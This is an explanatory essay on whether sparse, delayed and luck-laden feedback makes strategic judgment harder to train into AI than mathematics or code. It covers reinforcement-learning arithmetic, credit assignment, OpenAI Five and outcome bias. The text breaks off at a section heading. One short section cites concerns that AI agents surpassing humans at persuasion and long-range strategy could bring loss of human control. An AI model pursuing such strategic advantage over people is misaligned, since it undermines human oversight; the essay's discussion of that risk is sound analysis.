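# Sparse, delayed and confounded feedback as an obstacle to training strategic judgment in AI

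## The claim, and how AI systems learn from outcomes

Strategic judgment is the ability to choose actions for their long-term effects when others will respond and there is rarely a chance to go back and try something else. A party leader needs it when she decides whether to join a coalition government as the junior partner. Joining gives her party ministries now, but voters may blame it for the government's failures at the next election. Rival parties will reposition themselves in the meantime, and if she joins, nobody will see how her party would have done in opposition. A company's managers need strategic judgment when they sell a product at a loss for years to win market share, which is profitable only if competitors give way and customers stay after the price goes up.

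Business scholars define strategy in similar terms. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate among management scholars and computer scientists, Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan describes it as "choosing present actions that create superior future value". Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University adds that the choice is made under uncertainty and against competitors. Neither of them includes in the definition that the choice is hard to repeat, but this belongs there when the subject is training, because a machine learns mostly by repetition.

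AI systems have become very good at mathematics and programming, largely through a training method that needs a quick and reliable score for every attempt. Strategic decisions can seldom be scored this way, so several researchers expect strategic judgment to lag behind. Whether they are right depends on the details of the training.

### Attempt, score, update

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is first trained to predict text. Its developers feed it an enormous amount of human writing and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to the words that come next. Toner (2025), in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, points out that this is a form of imitation. It pulls the model towards what people have already written, and so towards roughly human performance.

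In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a number, and the training program changes the parameters to make behaviour that scored well more likely. This cycle repeats. Researchers call one complete attempt, from the starting situation to the final score, an episode.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of one such training run. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they trained a model named R1-Zero. Take a single mathematics problem. The model writes 16 separate solutions, which differ because it draws each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A program checks the final answer of each. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0 (the real run also rewarded correct formatting). The training program then compares each attempt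 with the other attempts at the same problem:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's score, m is the group's average score, and s is the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The result, A, is called the attempt's advantage. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage rises to about +3.9, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. The update raises the probability of the words in better solutions and lowers it for the words in worse ones, in proportion to A. To keep the update steady, the method caps the credit a single update can give for changing an attempt's probability and penalizes the model for drifting far from a recent copy of itself.

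Nobody has to explain to the model why a solution worked, but the method depends entirely on comparing attempts. When all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, r equals m for each one and the model learns nothing from the problem. A single attempt would also have an advantage of zero whatever the outcome, because its score is the average. Other algorithms avoid this by learning to estimate the expected score and comparing the attempt with that, but Guo and colleagues note that such an estimate is hard to learn when the only feedback is the final result. The advantage also applies to the solution as a whole, so a useless detour in a correct solution gets credit too. Only a large number of attempts will separate the steps that helped from those that didn't.

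DeepSeek's training run scored about 5.3 million attempts, with 512 attempts across 32 problems in each of 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team gave it no worked solutions to copy during this stage. But reinforcement learning would have had nothing to select from if the model had begun at 0%. Guo and colleagues credit the underlying model's earlier training on a great deal of mathematics and code with supplying plausible candidate solutions.

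### Why mathematics and code suit this training

DeepSeek's run used a verifiable reward, a score that an automatic check can assign reliably. The check compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs submitted code against a set of tests. In a review of 2025 quoted in Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote that training on such rewards had become the standard new stage in building a language model. Developers previously relied on people to rate answers, which Toner explains held training back. If a person must check every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay graders to check, and hard tasks need expensive graders. When a program does the checking, the main limit is computing power.

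In November 2025, *Verifiability*, by Karpathy, gave three conditions that a task must meet before an AI system can practise it in this way. The task must be resettable, so that the system can start a new attempt; efficient, so that the system can make a great many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any attempt. A mathematics problem easily meets all three. The developer can pose the same problem 16 times, the attempts run side by side on a computer, and checking each answer takes a moment.

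The party leader's coalition decision meets none of these conditions. She cannot reopen the negotiations from the same starting position, because the other parties remember what she did. If elections come every four or five years, she will face only a handful in her career. No program could calculate from her party's next result how good the decision was.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks real quality closely, and the score ranks solutions by degree instead of only passing or failing them. His example of a task that lacks these properties is devising a new diet. Anyone can propose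 eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that benefits a population would take years. A ten-year corporate strategy looks similarly hard to verify, unlike a contest problem.

Toner stresses that a definite answer is not enough to train an AI system on a question. Whether a reaction will produce a certain substance is a matter of fact, but someone has to run the experiment to find out. Similarly, a merger may have a definite effect on a company's value in ten years, but a training run this month can't use that result.

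DeepSeek's experience suggests that even short delays in feedback can hinder training. Guo and colleagues report that they had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning much to software engineering because evaluations took too long, and that the finished model improved little there. Those delays came from running programs and were far shorter than an electoral cycle. They were also an engineering problem on which the industry has since made progress. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in an interview with Patel (2026), *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that models were writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic and some other places. He called that a weak criterion, but the direction is clear enough. A delay can go from a serious obstacle to a modest one within a year, provided that the outcome exists inside a computer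 and the developer only has to wait for it.

### Who holds the claim

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, computer scientists then at Harvard, divide work into two sorts. Engineers, architects and artists make things that people can evaluate on their own merits. Leaders of companies and countries choose strategies, and a strategy "cannot be assessed with confidence until it is implemented". Barak and Edelman's examples of long-term goals are maximising a company's market value over the next decade and a country's GDP over the next generation. Even in hindsight, it can be unclear whether a leader succeeded, and they cite Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, as an example. They also cite Steve Jobs, who succeeded at Apple but not at NeXT.

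On this account, bridge design counts as short-term work even though a bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. The classification therefore depends less on how long the consequences last than on whether an early test can predict them.

Barak and Edelman add that the training signal may shrink as more actions precede a reward, and that chess programs could return to a position and try another move, which nobody can do in the real world. They argue separately that the world becomes too unpredictable at long range for extra intelligence to help much. That argument is more about the value of strategic skill than the difficulty of acquiring it, and either could be true without the other.

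Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, which was fair in 2022 but is no longer true. Its successes since then, though, have come largely where they expected AI to excel, in software and other work that someone can grade as soon as it is delivered. Their division of occupations is less convincing. A reader replied beneath the essay that mathematicians and engineers also make long-range plans, citing Richard Hamilton, whose outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture showed its worth only when Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. This is a good objection, because most jobs include work on both sides of the division, and a mathematician who picks a research programme is doing something close to strategy, though without an opponent.

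Karpathy reaches the same view from the practice of training. He writes that AI progresses quickly on tasks a program can check, possibly beyond the best experts, and lags on others, including creative and strategic tasks. Skills that a system cannot practise have to come from imitation or from what he calls the "magic of generalization", the tendency of training on one task to improve performance on another. He offers this as an observation in a short post and cites no measurements. The lag is also hard to measure. Wei supports his own law by noting that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, but he concedes that a benchmark without a quick and objective score would struggle to become popular. The record of progress therefore comes mostly from tasks that are easy to score, and part of the apparent lag in strategy may reflect the difficulty of measuring how good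 the systems are at it.

Csaszar argues that a chess program learns from winning and losing, while strategy has no equivalent signal of performance. He calls this the "primary bottleneck", but still concludes that AI can do strategy if scholars build the measuring tools that would make strategy verifiable. Hullman thinks past data may show what works for routine decisions such as marketing campaigns. For big decisions where the aim is to do something new, she finds it unclear what the correct answers in a training set would look like.

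Not all sceptics about AI strategy think poor feedback is the obstacle. In the same debate, Teppo Felin of the University of Utah argues that AI cannot do strategy because it recombines patterns from past data, whereas strategists form new causal theories about futures that have not happened. He imagines a language model trained on all the scientific text of 1633, which would have contradicted Galileo. If Felin is right, the obstacle is how AI works, and better feedback would not help.

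### Why it comes up in debates about AI risk

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that people worried about human extinction or permanent loss of control should pay particular attention to when AI agents become better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The skills it lists include predicting individuals and groups, persuading people and building coalitions, and planning over years while adjusting to events. On this view, the gravest dangers from AI agents won't arrive before human-level strategic skill does, so it matters a great deal when that skill arrives.

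Barak and Edelman consider the same danger by imagining two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one in which AI does everything. If AI has little advantage in long-range strategy, the first firm can hold its own, and by analogy so can humanity. This is limited comfort, because they expect AI to surpass people at hacking, and they set aside the harm that humans may do with AI as a separate and real risk.

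### The argument in four premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

P1. Very high skill comes from many reliably scored attempts.

P2. Strategic outcomes are few, arrive late, and reflect luck and other causes as well as the quality of the decision.

P3. No earlier signal stands in for those outcomes well enough.

P4. No other source supplies the skill.

Conclusion: strategic judgment in AI will lag behind code and mathematics.

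P1 describes the recent record fairly well, as DeepSeek's run illustrates, but P4 is needed to rule out other routes. People who state the claim tend to have P2 in mind. Few would deny it outright, though how much damage each defect does has to be calculated. P2 proves little on its own. In the bridge example, the real outcome is decades away, yet engineers train perfectly well on load tests. The claim also needs P3 and P4, which are the premises informed people disagree about.

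Toner's essay centers on two questions that correspond closely to P3 and P4. The first is where else, beyond mathematics and coding, a program can grade answers to hard problems. Finding many such areas would undermine P3. The second is how much training on gradable tasks improves performance on other tasks, and a large improvement would undermine P4. In 2025 she guessed that developers would find some new gradable areas, a small share of what people want from AI, and that the spillover would then be large enough for modest hand-made training sets to cover the rest. Guo and colleagues were more cautious, writing that for tasks without a reliable reward, scaling up pure reinforcement learning "remains an open challenge".

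Amodei almost entirely disagrees with the claim. He told Patel that his one bit of fundamental uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was almost sure that AI would manage these too, because Anthropic already saw substantial generalization from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. He runs a company that sells such systems and gave no figures for the generalization, so this is informed testimony and little more.

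Patel's reply in the same exchange raises another problem for P4. He observed that people also become good at things for which they get no clear feedback. Statesmen and chief executives learn from the same late and scarce outcomes that supposedly keep AI systems from learning strategic judgment. Either they have some other source of skill, which an AI system might also be able to use, or they are less skilled than their reputations suggest, in which case the human standard is not hard to beat. The conclusion compares AI's strategic judgment with its mathematical ability, not with human judgment, so a system could be far worse at strategy than at algebra and still be better at strategy than a government cabinet.

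The four premises support the conclusion that strategic judgment is harder to train, but not that it is impossible to train. "Harder" means that it would come later, be more expensive, or depend on somebody inventing a better measure. Proving impossibility would require showing that no early signal and no transfer from other skills could ever be enough, and none of the proponents of the feedback argument attempts this. Barak and Edelman expressly do not rule out an AI system that conceives and carries out long-term plans. They claim only that AI would have no great competitive advantage in doing so.

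## Outcomes that arrive late

The result of a strategic choice can be delayed by the number of steps before it arrives or by the calendar time that passes. A match of the video game Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, and in that time a computer player may choose some 20,000 actions before it wins or loses. A party leader considering a coalition makes one choice and waits four years for an election. Real strategy usually has both delays, since the leader will make many more choices during those four years. The complaint that strategic feedback comes too late covers both delays, but they do different damage, and developers can do far more about the steps than about the years.

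### Many steps before the score

When one score follows many actions, a learner has to work out which actions caused it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys it in language models and describes how it has grown. A model solving a hard contest problem may write 30,000 tokens (words or word fragments). An agent, a model that acts by browsing the web, running programs or editing files, often takes 10 to 100 turns, each many tokens long. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If a task fails because of a wrong command at turn 3, the simplest training methods penalize the dozens of sensible actions after it just as heavily.

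The formula behind these methods shows why. DeepSeek's training method belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods, where the policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. After one episode of H steps, the basic method estimates how to change the parameters like this:

g = (R − b) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_H)

R is the final score, and b is a baseline, usually the average score on the task. Each step has its own u, the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action taken at that step more likely. Formally, u_t = ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), the gradient of the log-probability that the policy π gives to action a_t in situation s_t. The factor R − b is DeepSeek's advantage before dividing by the spread of scores, and it is the same for every action in the episode.

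On average this estimate points the right way, because an action that doesn't affect the outcome turns up in good and bad episodes alike, so its pushes cancel out. But this takes many episodes, and longer episodes require more of them. Suppose an agent makes H choices in a row, picking left or right with equal probability, and wins exactly when it goes left at step 7. In a simple version of the formula, with b at 0.5, every choice gets a push of 0.25 towards left or right. The push at step 7 is always towards left, while the direction at every other step is random. Over N episodes, the average push at step 7 stays at 0.25, while each of the others shrinks to about 0.25/√N. The combined size of those H − 1 random pushes is about 0.25 × √(H/N). The noise is therefore at least as large as the signal until N reaches about H, which means 100 episodes for a task of 100 steps and 20,000 for a task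 as long as a Dota 2 match. Since a neural network uses the same parameters at every step, the random pushes interfere with the useful one.

More generally, the variance of the estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. This figure is loose because it measures noise by variance (the typical error grows only tenfold) and because tasks differ in how many of their steps matter.

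A better baseline would help. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the average score is a poor baseline for long tasks. An agent looking for a fact has much better prospects after a successful search than after a failed one, yet DeepSeek's method compares both with the same starting average. In an experiment with a search task, the gap between that average and the agent's real prospects could become severe as the researchers allowed more turns. In extreme cases, subtracting the average adds noise. A learned value function, which estimates the prospects again at each step, is steadier but takes time to train. Its errors also bias the updates, as *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) explains.

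These are weaknesses of particular methods, and researchers are finding ways around them. Zhang's survey includes 56 credit assignment methods published between January 2024 and July 2026. One, VinePPO, stops a solution partway and has the model finish it several times from there. If six of eight completions are correct when they start before a step, but only two of eight when they start after it, the step was probably a mistake. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) describes a method that randomly changes the parameters instead of the actions. Each change lasts for the whole episode, so this source of noise no longer accumulates step by step, although the paper does not claim that the total noise is independent of episode length. Such remedies require computing power, which a developer can buy.

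### Dead ends

Credit assignment is only possible if some attempts succeed. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes credit assignment from exploration, the problem of finding a course of action that works at all. The most pessimistic argument about long tasks, Claim 4 in Barak and Edelman's essay, concerns exploration. In their example, a system gets its reward only after H steps and may take an action at any step that leads to a dead end, so the chance of a meaningful signal falls exponentially with H.

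If each step independently carries a probability p of an unrecoverable error, an attempt of H steps avoids such errors with probability (1 − p)^H. With p at 1%, 37% of 100-step attempts succeed, but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step attempts do, or one in 23,000. At 1,000 steps, a training run that compares attempts in groups of 16 would get no training signal from almost every group, because all 16 attempts would fail. DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts would have included about 230 successes at that length. At 10,000 steps, no feasible amount of computing would produce even one.

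If the error rate falls to 0.1%, 37% of 1,000-step attempts succeed, the same share as for 100-step attempts at the earlier rate. The success rate depends roughly on the product of H and p, and training reduces p. A developer can therefore train the system on 100-step tasks, where successes are common, and move on to longer ones as its errors become rarer. This relies on a property that *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls horizon generalization, in which practice at reaching nearby goals makes a system better at reaching distant ones. The paper notes that the number of possible solutions often grows exponentially with the horizon, and that the need for long-horizon data rules out several uses of reinforcement learning, including health care. It proposes reducing the need for that data.

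Claim 4 also depends on errors being fatal and on all failures looking alike. A party that joins the wrong coalition can usually leave it, though with some loss. And if the developer rewards partial progress, an attempt that fails at step 900 scores better than one that fails at step 9, so failures provide information too. Barak and Edelman allow for some of this by writing that the signal "may" decrease. As a corollary, they predict that there will be powerful AI systems whose training rewards only short spans of action, even when users employ them over long ones. DeepSeek's model, which was trained on text prediction and then on single contest problems, fits that prediction.

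### What theory says about long tasks

Theorists have asked how many episodes a learner needs as tasks get longer, if it uses the best possible algorithm. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number must grow in proportion to the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that depends on the horizon only through its logarithm, which doubles when a task lengthens from 100 steps to 10,000.

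The algorithm achieves this by reusing experience. Whenever the learner takes an action in some state (a complete description of the situation), it records what happened next. To judge a plan it has never tried, it combines recorded events from different episodes into a simulated one. Longer episodes also contain more events to record, which partly offsets the difficulty of their length.

This first algorithm would take exponentially long to run. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found a practical one that also needs fewer episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number is

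SA/ε² + S²A/ε

where S is the number of possible states, A is the number of available actions, and ε is how far short of the best policy the learner may fall. The first term is what a learner would need if every episode had only one step. With 10 states, 2 actions and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 4,000 episodes, and H appears only in the logarithmic factors.

This does not contradict Claim 4, because the two describe different learners. Barak and Edelman's learner gets only a score of zero from a failed attempt, while the theorists' learner also observes where it went wrong. After a few visits to a dead end, it knows which action leads there and can avoid it, even if it has never completed the task. The exponential collapse therefore comes from ignoring everything except the final score, not from a long horizon alone.

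Most of the proofs' assumptions fit strategy poorly, which limits how much of this carries over. The proofs assume a finite list of states and actions, and the learner must meet the same states often enough to learn what follows from each. A situation described by just 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states. With 10 actions, the first term of the formula alone comes to about a billion episodes. Systems that generalize between similar situations can do better, but these theorems don't cover them. The rules that turn one state into the next must also be the same at every step. If they vary from step to step, some dependence on the horizon is unavoidable, as Zhang, Ji and Du note, and the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to H. Rivals who adapt during a long contest would violate this assumption in much the same way. The proofs also require rewards that are never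 negative and total at most 1 per episode, so a long task offers no more to win than a short one. Finally, they measure the experience needed in episodes, so an episode of four years counts the same as one of four seconds.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives some experimental support to the idea that a long horizon need not make training impractical. The researchers had networks of different sizes label handwritten digits, and lengthened the task artificially by making the training program credit each reward to earlier and earlier actions, up to a horizon of 256. The best network size for a given amount of computing followed a power law, and a longer horizon mostly changed the constant in front of it, with little effect on the exponent. In this experiment, then, a longer horizon increased the computing needed but did not prevent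 training. However, no digit depended on the label the network gave to the previous one, so the experiment reproduced the difficulty of assigning delayed credit but not the risk that an early mistake rules out later success.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a harder test, since its early mistakes do carry forward. Two teams of five gather resources and try to destroy each other's base on a map that each team can see only in part. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play the game. The system chose an action about every eighth of a second, or roughly 20,000 per match, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. It played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the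 117 characters.

The team also directly tested how far ahead the system could learn to look. One setting controls how strongly the training program discounts later rewards, and so how far into the future a reward still counts towards present actions. The researchers took a skilled version that looked about three minutes ahead and continued training it with longer settings. Performance improved up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes (several thousand steps), though the gains diminished towards the end.

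Barak and Edelman knew of such successes in games when they wrote in 2022, and OpenAI Five does not refute Claim 4 as they stated it. The system had a value function, and it received rewards along the way for things like collecting resources, which the team considered important to its success. But OpenAI Five shows that a delay of many thousands of steps does not prevent a system from becoming skilled when a developer can repeat the task at will. OpenAI repeated it mostly by running many matches at once. Each practice match ran at about half normal speed, because the machines could then host more than twice as many. The system processed about two million frames of play every two seconds for 180 days, spread over ten months.

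### Years before the score

OpenAI's team also faced a small version of the other delay. A practice match could take up to two hours, so a training program that waited for complete matches played with the newest parameters could update only once every two hours. By April 2019 OpenAI Five had gone through about 220,000 rounds of updating, which would have taken 50 years at that rate.

The team first tried letting the updates continue while matches finished. The data then arrived hours late, from a version of the system thousands of small adjustments out of date, and Berner and colleagues report that what the program learned from it was often useless or destructive. So the team had the machines send in data after every 34 seconds of play, and used the value function's estimate in place of the unknown result. Even then, in tests on the early part of training, data that lagged by about eight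 rounds, or a few minutes, slowed learning significantly.

If the wait were four years instead of two hours, and each update needed the results of the previous one, 1,000 successive updates would take 4,000 years. OpenAI Five's training used 220,000 updates, and DeepSeek's run took 10,400 steps, so 1,000 is comparatively few.

Running more copies in parallel does not shorten the wait. A million copies, each advising a different organization, would deliver a million results after four years, but those results would all inform a single update. More attempts give a more accurate estimate of how to improve the current behaviour, but once that behaviour changes, the system meets new situations, and only new attempts can show how to handle them. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) found that the largest useful number of parallel examples per update ranged from about 20 for a small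 image network to more than 10 million for other tasks. Past that point, extra examples barely reduced the number of updates needed. Returns fell off well before any such limit in Dota 2, where eight times as much data per update made early training only about 2.5 times faster.

The figure of 4,000 years assumes that each group of copies starts only after the previous group's results are in, and a developer could relax that. If a new group started every month, the first results would arrive after four years and more would follow monthly, so a thousand updates would take about 87 years. But each update would rely on decisions made by a version 48 updates old, and in Dota 2 a lag of eight already harmed training. Methods that tolerate old data better would help, as would a learner that gets more out of each result. If ten updates were enough, training would take 40 years even without overlap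 between groups. That is about the length of a political career, and human politicians do learn something from the few elections they fight. But nobody has shown that today's training methods could build great skill from ten updates.

The claim about strategic judgment therefore depends on calendar delay. Delay in steps makes training more expensive and can make it fail, but developers have overcome delays of thousands of steps by running more attempts. They can't make an election happen sooner. Even calendar delay is an obstacle only when a system has to wait for the real outcome before it can learn. OpenAI Five didn't wait for its matches to end, because its estimate of how they were going was good enough to learn from. Whether a system could have such an estimate two months into a coalition government is a question about premise P3.

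## Few outcomes and much luck

A party leader would find it hard to learn strategy from election results even if each one arrived the day after the decisions behind it. She sees only a few results in her career, and few comparable cases exist. Each result also depends partly on events that nobody could have foreseen, such as a recession or a rival's illness. Because of this luck, the same decision, made equally well, sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) lists "delayed and noisy feedback" among the features that make strategic decisions hard.

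Either problem alone would be manageable. Without luck, she could try each option once and know which was better. With thousands of cases, good and bad luck would average out. Together the two problems multiply, as the standard formula for planning an experiment shows:

n ≈ 7.85 × (σ/δ)²

Here n is the number of cases a learner needs, δ is the true difference in average results it is trying to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the results, which measures how much luck there is. The constant 7.85 reflects the conventional choice of a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). Doubling σ quadruples the number of cases needed. If cases also arrive a quarter as often, the learner waits 16 times as long. More cases reduce the error due to chance, but not the bias that arises when decisions are systematically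 linked to other causes of success.

### How many results it takes to see skill

It takes about 194 results to distinguish a strategist whose decisions succeed 60% of the time from one whose decisions succeed 50% of the time. If the better strategist succeeds 55% of the time, it takes about 780, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of results needed. These figures assume that the observer already knows the 50% rate. An observer who has to estimate both rates needs about 390 results from each strategist to distinguish 60% from 50%.

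The United States has held 60 presidential elections since 1788. At one every four years, 194 elections would take 776 years, and 780 would take more than 3,000. Angela Merkel governed Germany for 16 years and led her party into four federal elections. Few heads of government fight more than two or three wars, and few chief executives carry out more than a handful of large mergers. Some decisions come up far more often. A company that regularly buys small firms may complete a hundred purchases in a couple of decades, so its managers have some chance of learning from the results.

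In one respect these numbers overstate the problem. The 5% standard is a scientific convention for claiming knowledge, but a learner can favour whatever has worked better so far without waiting for proof. Suppose the 60% strategist and the 50% strategist have five results each. The better one has more successes about 50% of the time, the two tie 24% of the time, and the worse one is ahead 26% of the time. Someone who picks whoever is ahead will be right nearly twice as often as wrong. Reinforcement learning makes progress in much the same way, through small steps that are right on average, but it needs many of them because any one step may well be wrong.

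The number of cases needed also depends on how far apart people are in skill. Telling a 90% success rate from 50% takes only about ten cases, so gross incompetence can show up within a career. Differences among experienced rivals are probably much smaller, since each tries to cancel out the others' advantages.

### What a single result can teach

Information theory gives another measure of how little a learner gets from each result. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded provides, on average,

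H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, when p is 50%. At 10% the figure is 0.47, and at 1% it is only 0.08, because the learner could have predicted failure and been right nearly every time.

In a guessing game, someone trying to find a number between 1 and 1,000 who hears only "right" or "wrong" needs about 500 guesses on average. If the reply is "too high" or "too low", ten guesses are enough, because each reply can halve the remaining range and so gives close to one bit of information. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs on a similar task, memorizing a random number, and reports that the results matched the theory.

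Two analyses in autumn 2025 applied this reasoning to language models. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares reinforcement learning with training on text. Each token of text gives the model at most about 16 bits early in training, and perhaps 3 later, when the model can predict most of what comes next. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard reasoning problem may run to more than 10,000 tokens and yield less than one bit. For agents on long tasks, Ord guesses that an attempt takes around a million tokens. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He also cites the software entrepreneur Steve Newman's point that learning one bit per month from month-long projects is a slow way to make progress.

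*LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, derives the limit from the policy-gradient formula. The directions in which that formula moves the parameters depend only on what the system did, so only the final score carries information about what earns a reward. If the score records just a win or a loss, the update can contain at most one bit of such information, however long the episode and however large the model. DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts therefore supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. In its own experiments on mathematics problems, Thinking Machines found that training an add-on with as few as 3 million parameters worked as well as adjusting the whole 8-billion-parameter model. This result fits the claim that the training has little information to store, but does not prove it.

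The derivation of "one bit per episode" is sound, but it limits only what a learner can find out about the scoring rule from a single win-or-lose score. Ord accepts that a developer who scores partial success provides more information, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of it. Thinking Machines adds that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, because a system that also learns to predict what it observes could take in far more. In strategy, much of what a learner needs to learn is how other people will react, and it can observe their reactions whether it wins or loses.

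Some bits of information are also more useful for training than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning often improves a language model greatly within a few hundred steps, and sometimes noticeably within ten, even though this seems impossible with so little information. It argues that most of the information in text is irrelevant to any particular task, whereas the result of an attempt is entirely about the task. It still accepts that reinforcement learning provides little information, and concludes that the method works only when earlier training has already brought the model close to the skill it needs.

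This explanation works for mathematics, where a correct answer scores as correct every time. An election result is much less informative. Suppose an observer thinks a strategist is equally likely to have a 60% or a 50% chance of winning each election. A win or loss carries about one bit of information, but only about 0.007 bits of it help distinguish between the two possibilities, and the rest reflects luck. At that rate, the observer needs at least 137 results to accumulate the one bit required to determine the strategist's chance of winning.

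### When luck gets the credit

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles and their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, so the outcome was no further evidence of the quality of the thinking. They still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, an error Baron and Hershey called outcome bias. The first of their five studies had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the effect again.

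A good outcome is some evidence that a minister judged well if she knew things that her critics didn't. But people may trust success too readily. In a pilot for *Learning in a noisy world* (Chen, Jeong and Rigolizzo, 2026), 412 people read the same message asking a seller for a discount, and the researchers told some that it had worked and others that it had failed. Those told it had worked rated it more informative about how to negotiate (3.46 against 2.71 on a five-point scale). Chen and colleagues expect lucky successes to mislead learners more than unlucky failures do, but they had only planned the experiments that would test this.

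Reinforcement learning has outcome bias built in, because the score is the only measure of quality that the update uses. This does little harm over many cases, but over a few it can reward recklessness. Suppose a cautious policy always gains 1 point, while a reckless one gains 2 points 95% of the time and loses 50 points the other 5%. The reckless policy loses 0.6 points on average, but over ten cases it has a 60% chance of avoiding the large loss and scoring twice as much as the cautious policy. If 100 reckless leaders face ten crises each, about 60 of them will finish with better records than any cautious leader. A system trained to imitate the most successful leaders would therefore learn to be reckless.

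The basic policy-gradient update is still right on average in this example, because the rare loss of 50 points changes the system much more than each small gain does. But that average is over many possible training runs, and a developer with ten cases gets only one. More often than not, the system learns to take the risk. The opposite mistake can last even longer. A system that stops trying a sound option after early bad luck never gets the results that would correct the mistake.

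A learner who considers only closely similar cases is especially likely to overlook rare disasters. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* discusses models in which people choose whatever worked best in the most similar past situations, where similarity includes the recent run of results. In one example, at the 64th trial of an experiment with a rare loss of 10, someone who has just seen a loss is likely to have fewer than five similar experiences to draw on, compared with about 44 for someone who hasn't. A sample that small can easily contain no losses, so the person gives them too little weight. A prime minister looking for precedents has the same difficulty, since the more closely they must resemble her crisis, the fewer she will find.

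### Learning from one case

Organizations have to learn even from rare events, and *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two broad strategies for doing so. An organization can examine the few events it has in more detail, or it can construct experience of events that never happened. For example, an airline that has never had a crash can study its near-misses, and an army can play out a war on paper. The paper does not claim that these methods reliably produce valid knowledge or better performance. It also describes a tension between interpreting an event correctly and getting everyone in the organization to agree on the interpretation.

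Detail has a statistical limit, because everything observed in one case shares some of the same luck. An election campaign produces hundreds of polls, speeches and debates, but a single scandal may affect them all. If m observations each have correlation ρ with the others, they are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations for estimating an average. A hundred observations with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. Detail is more useful for working out how one event led to another, and a party can learn from a single campaign that its leaflets arrived after most people had voted. Constructed cases can be as numerous as the organization likes, but they are only as realistic as the assumptions that went into them.

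### Subtracting the luck

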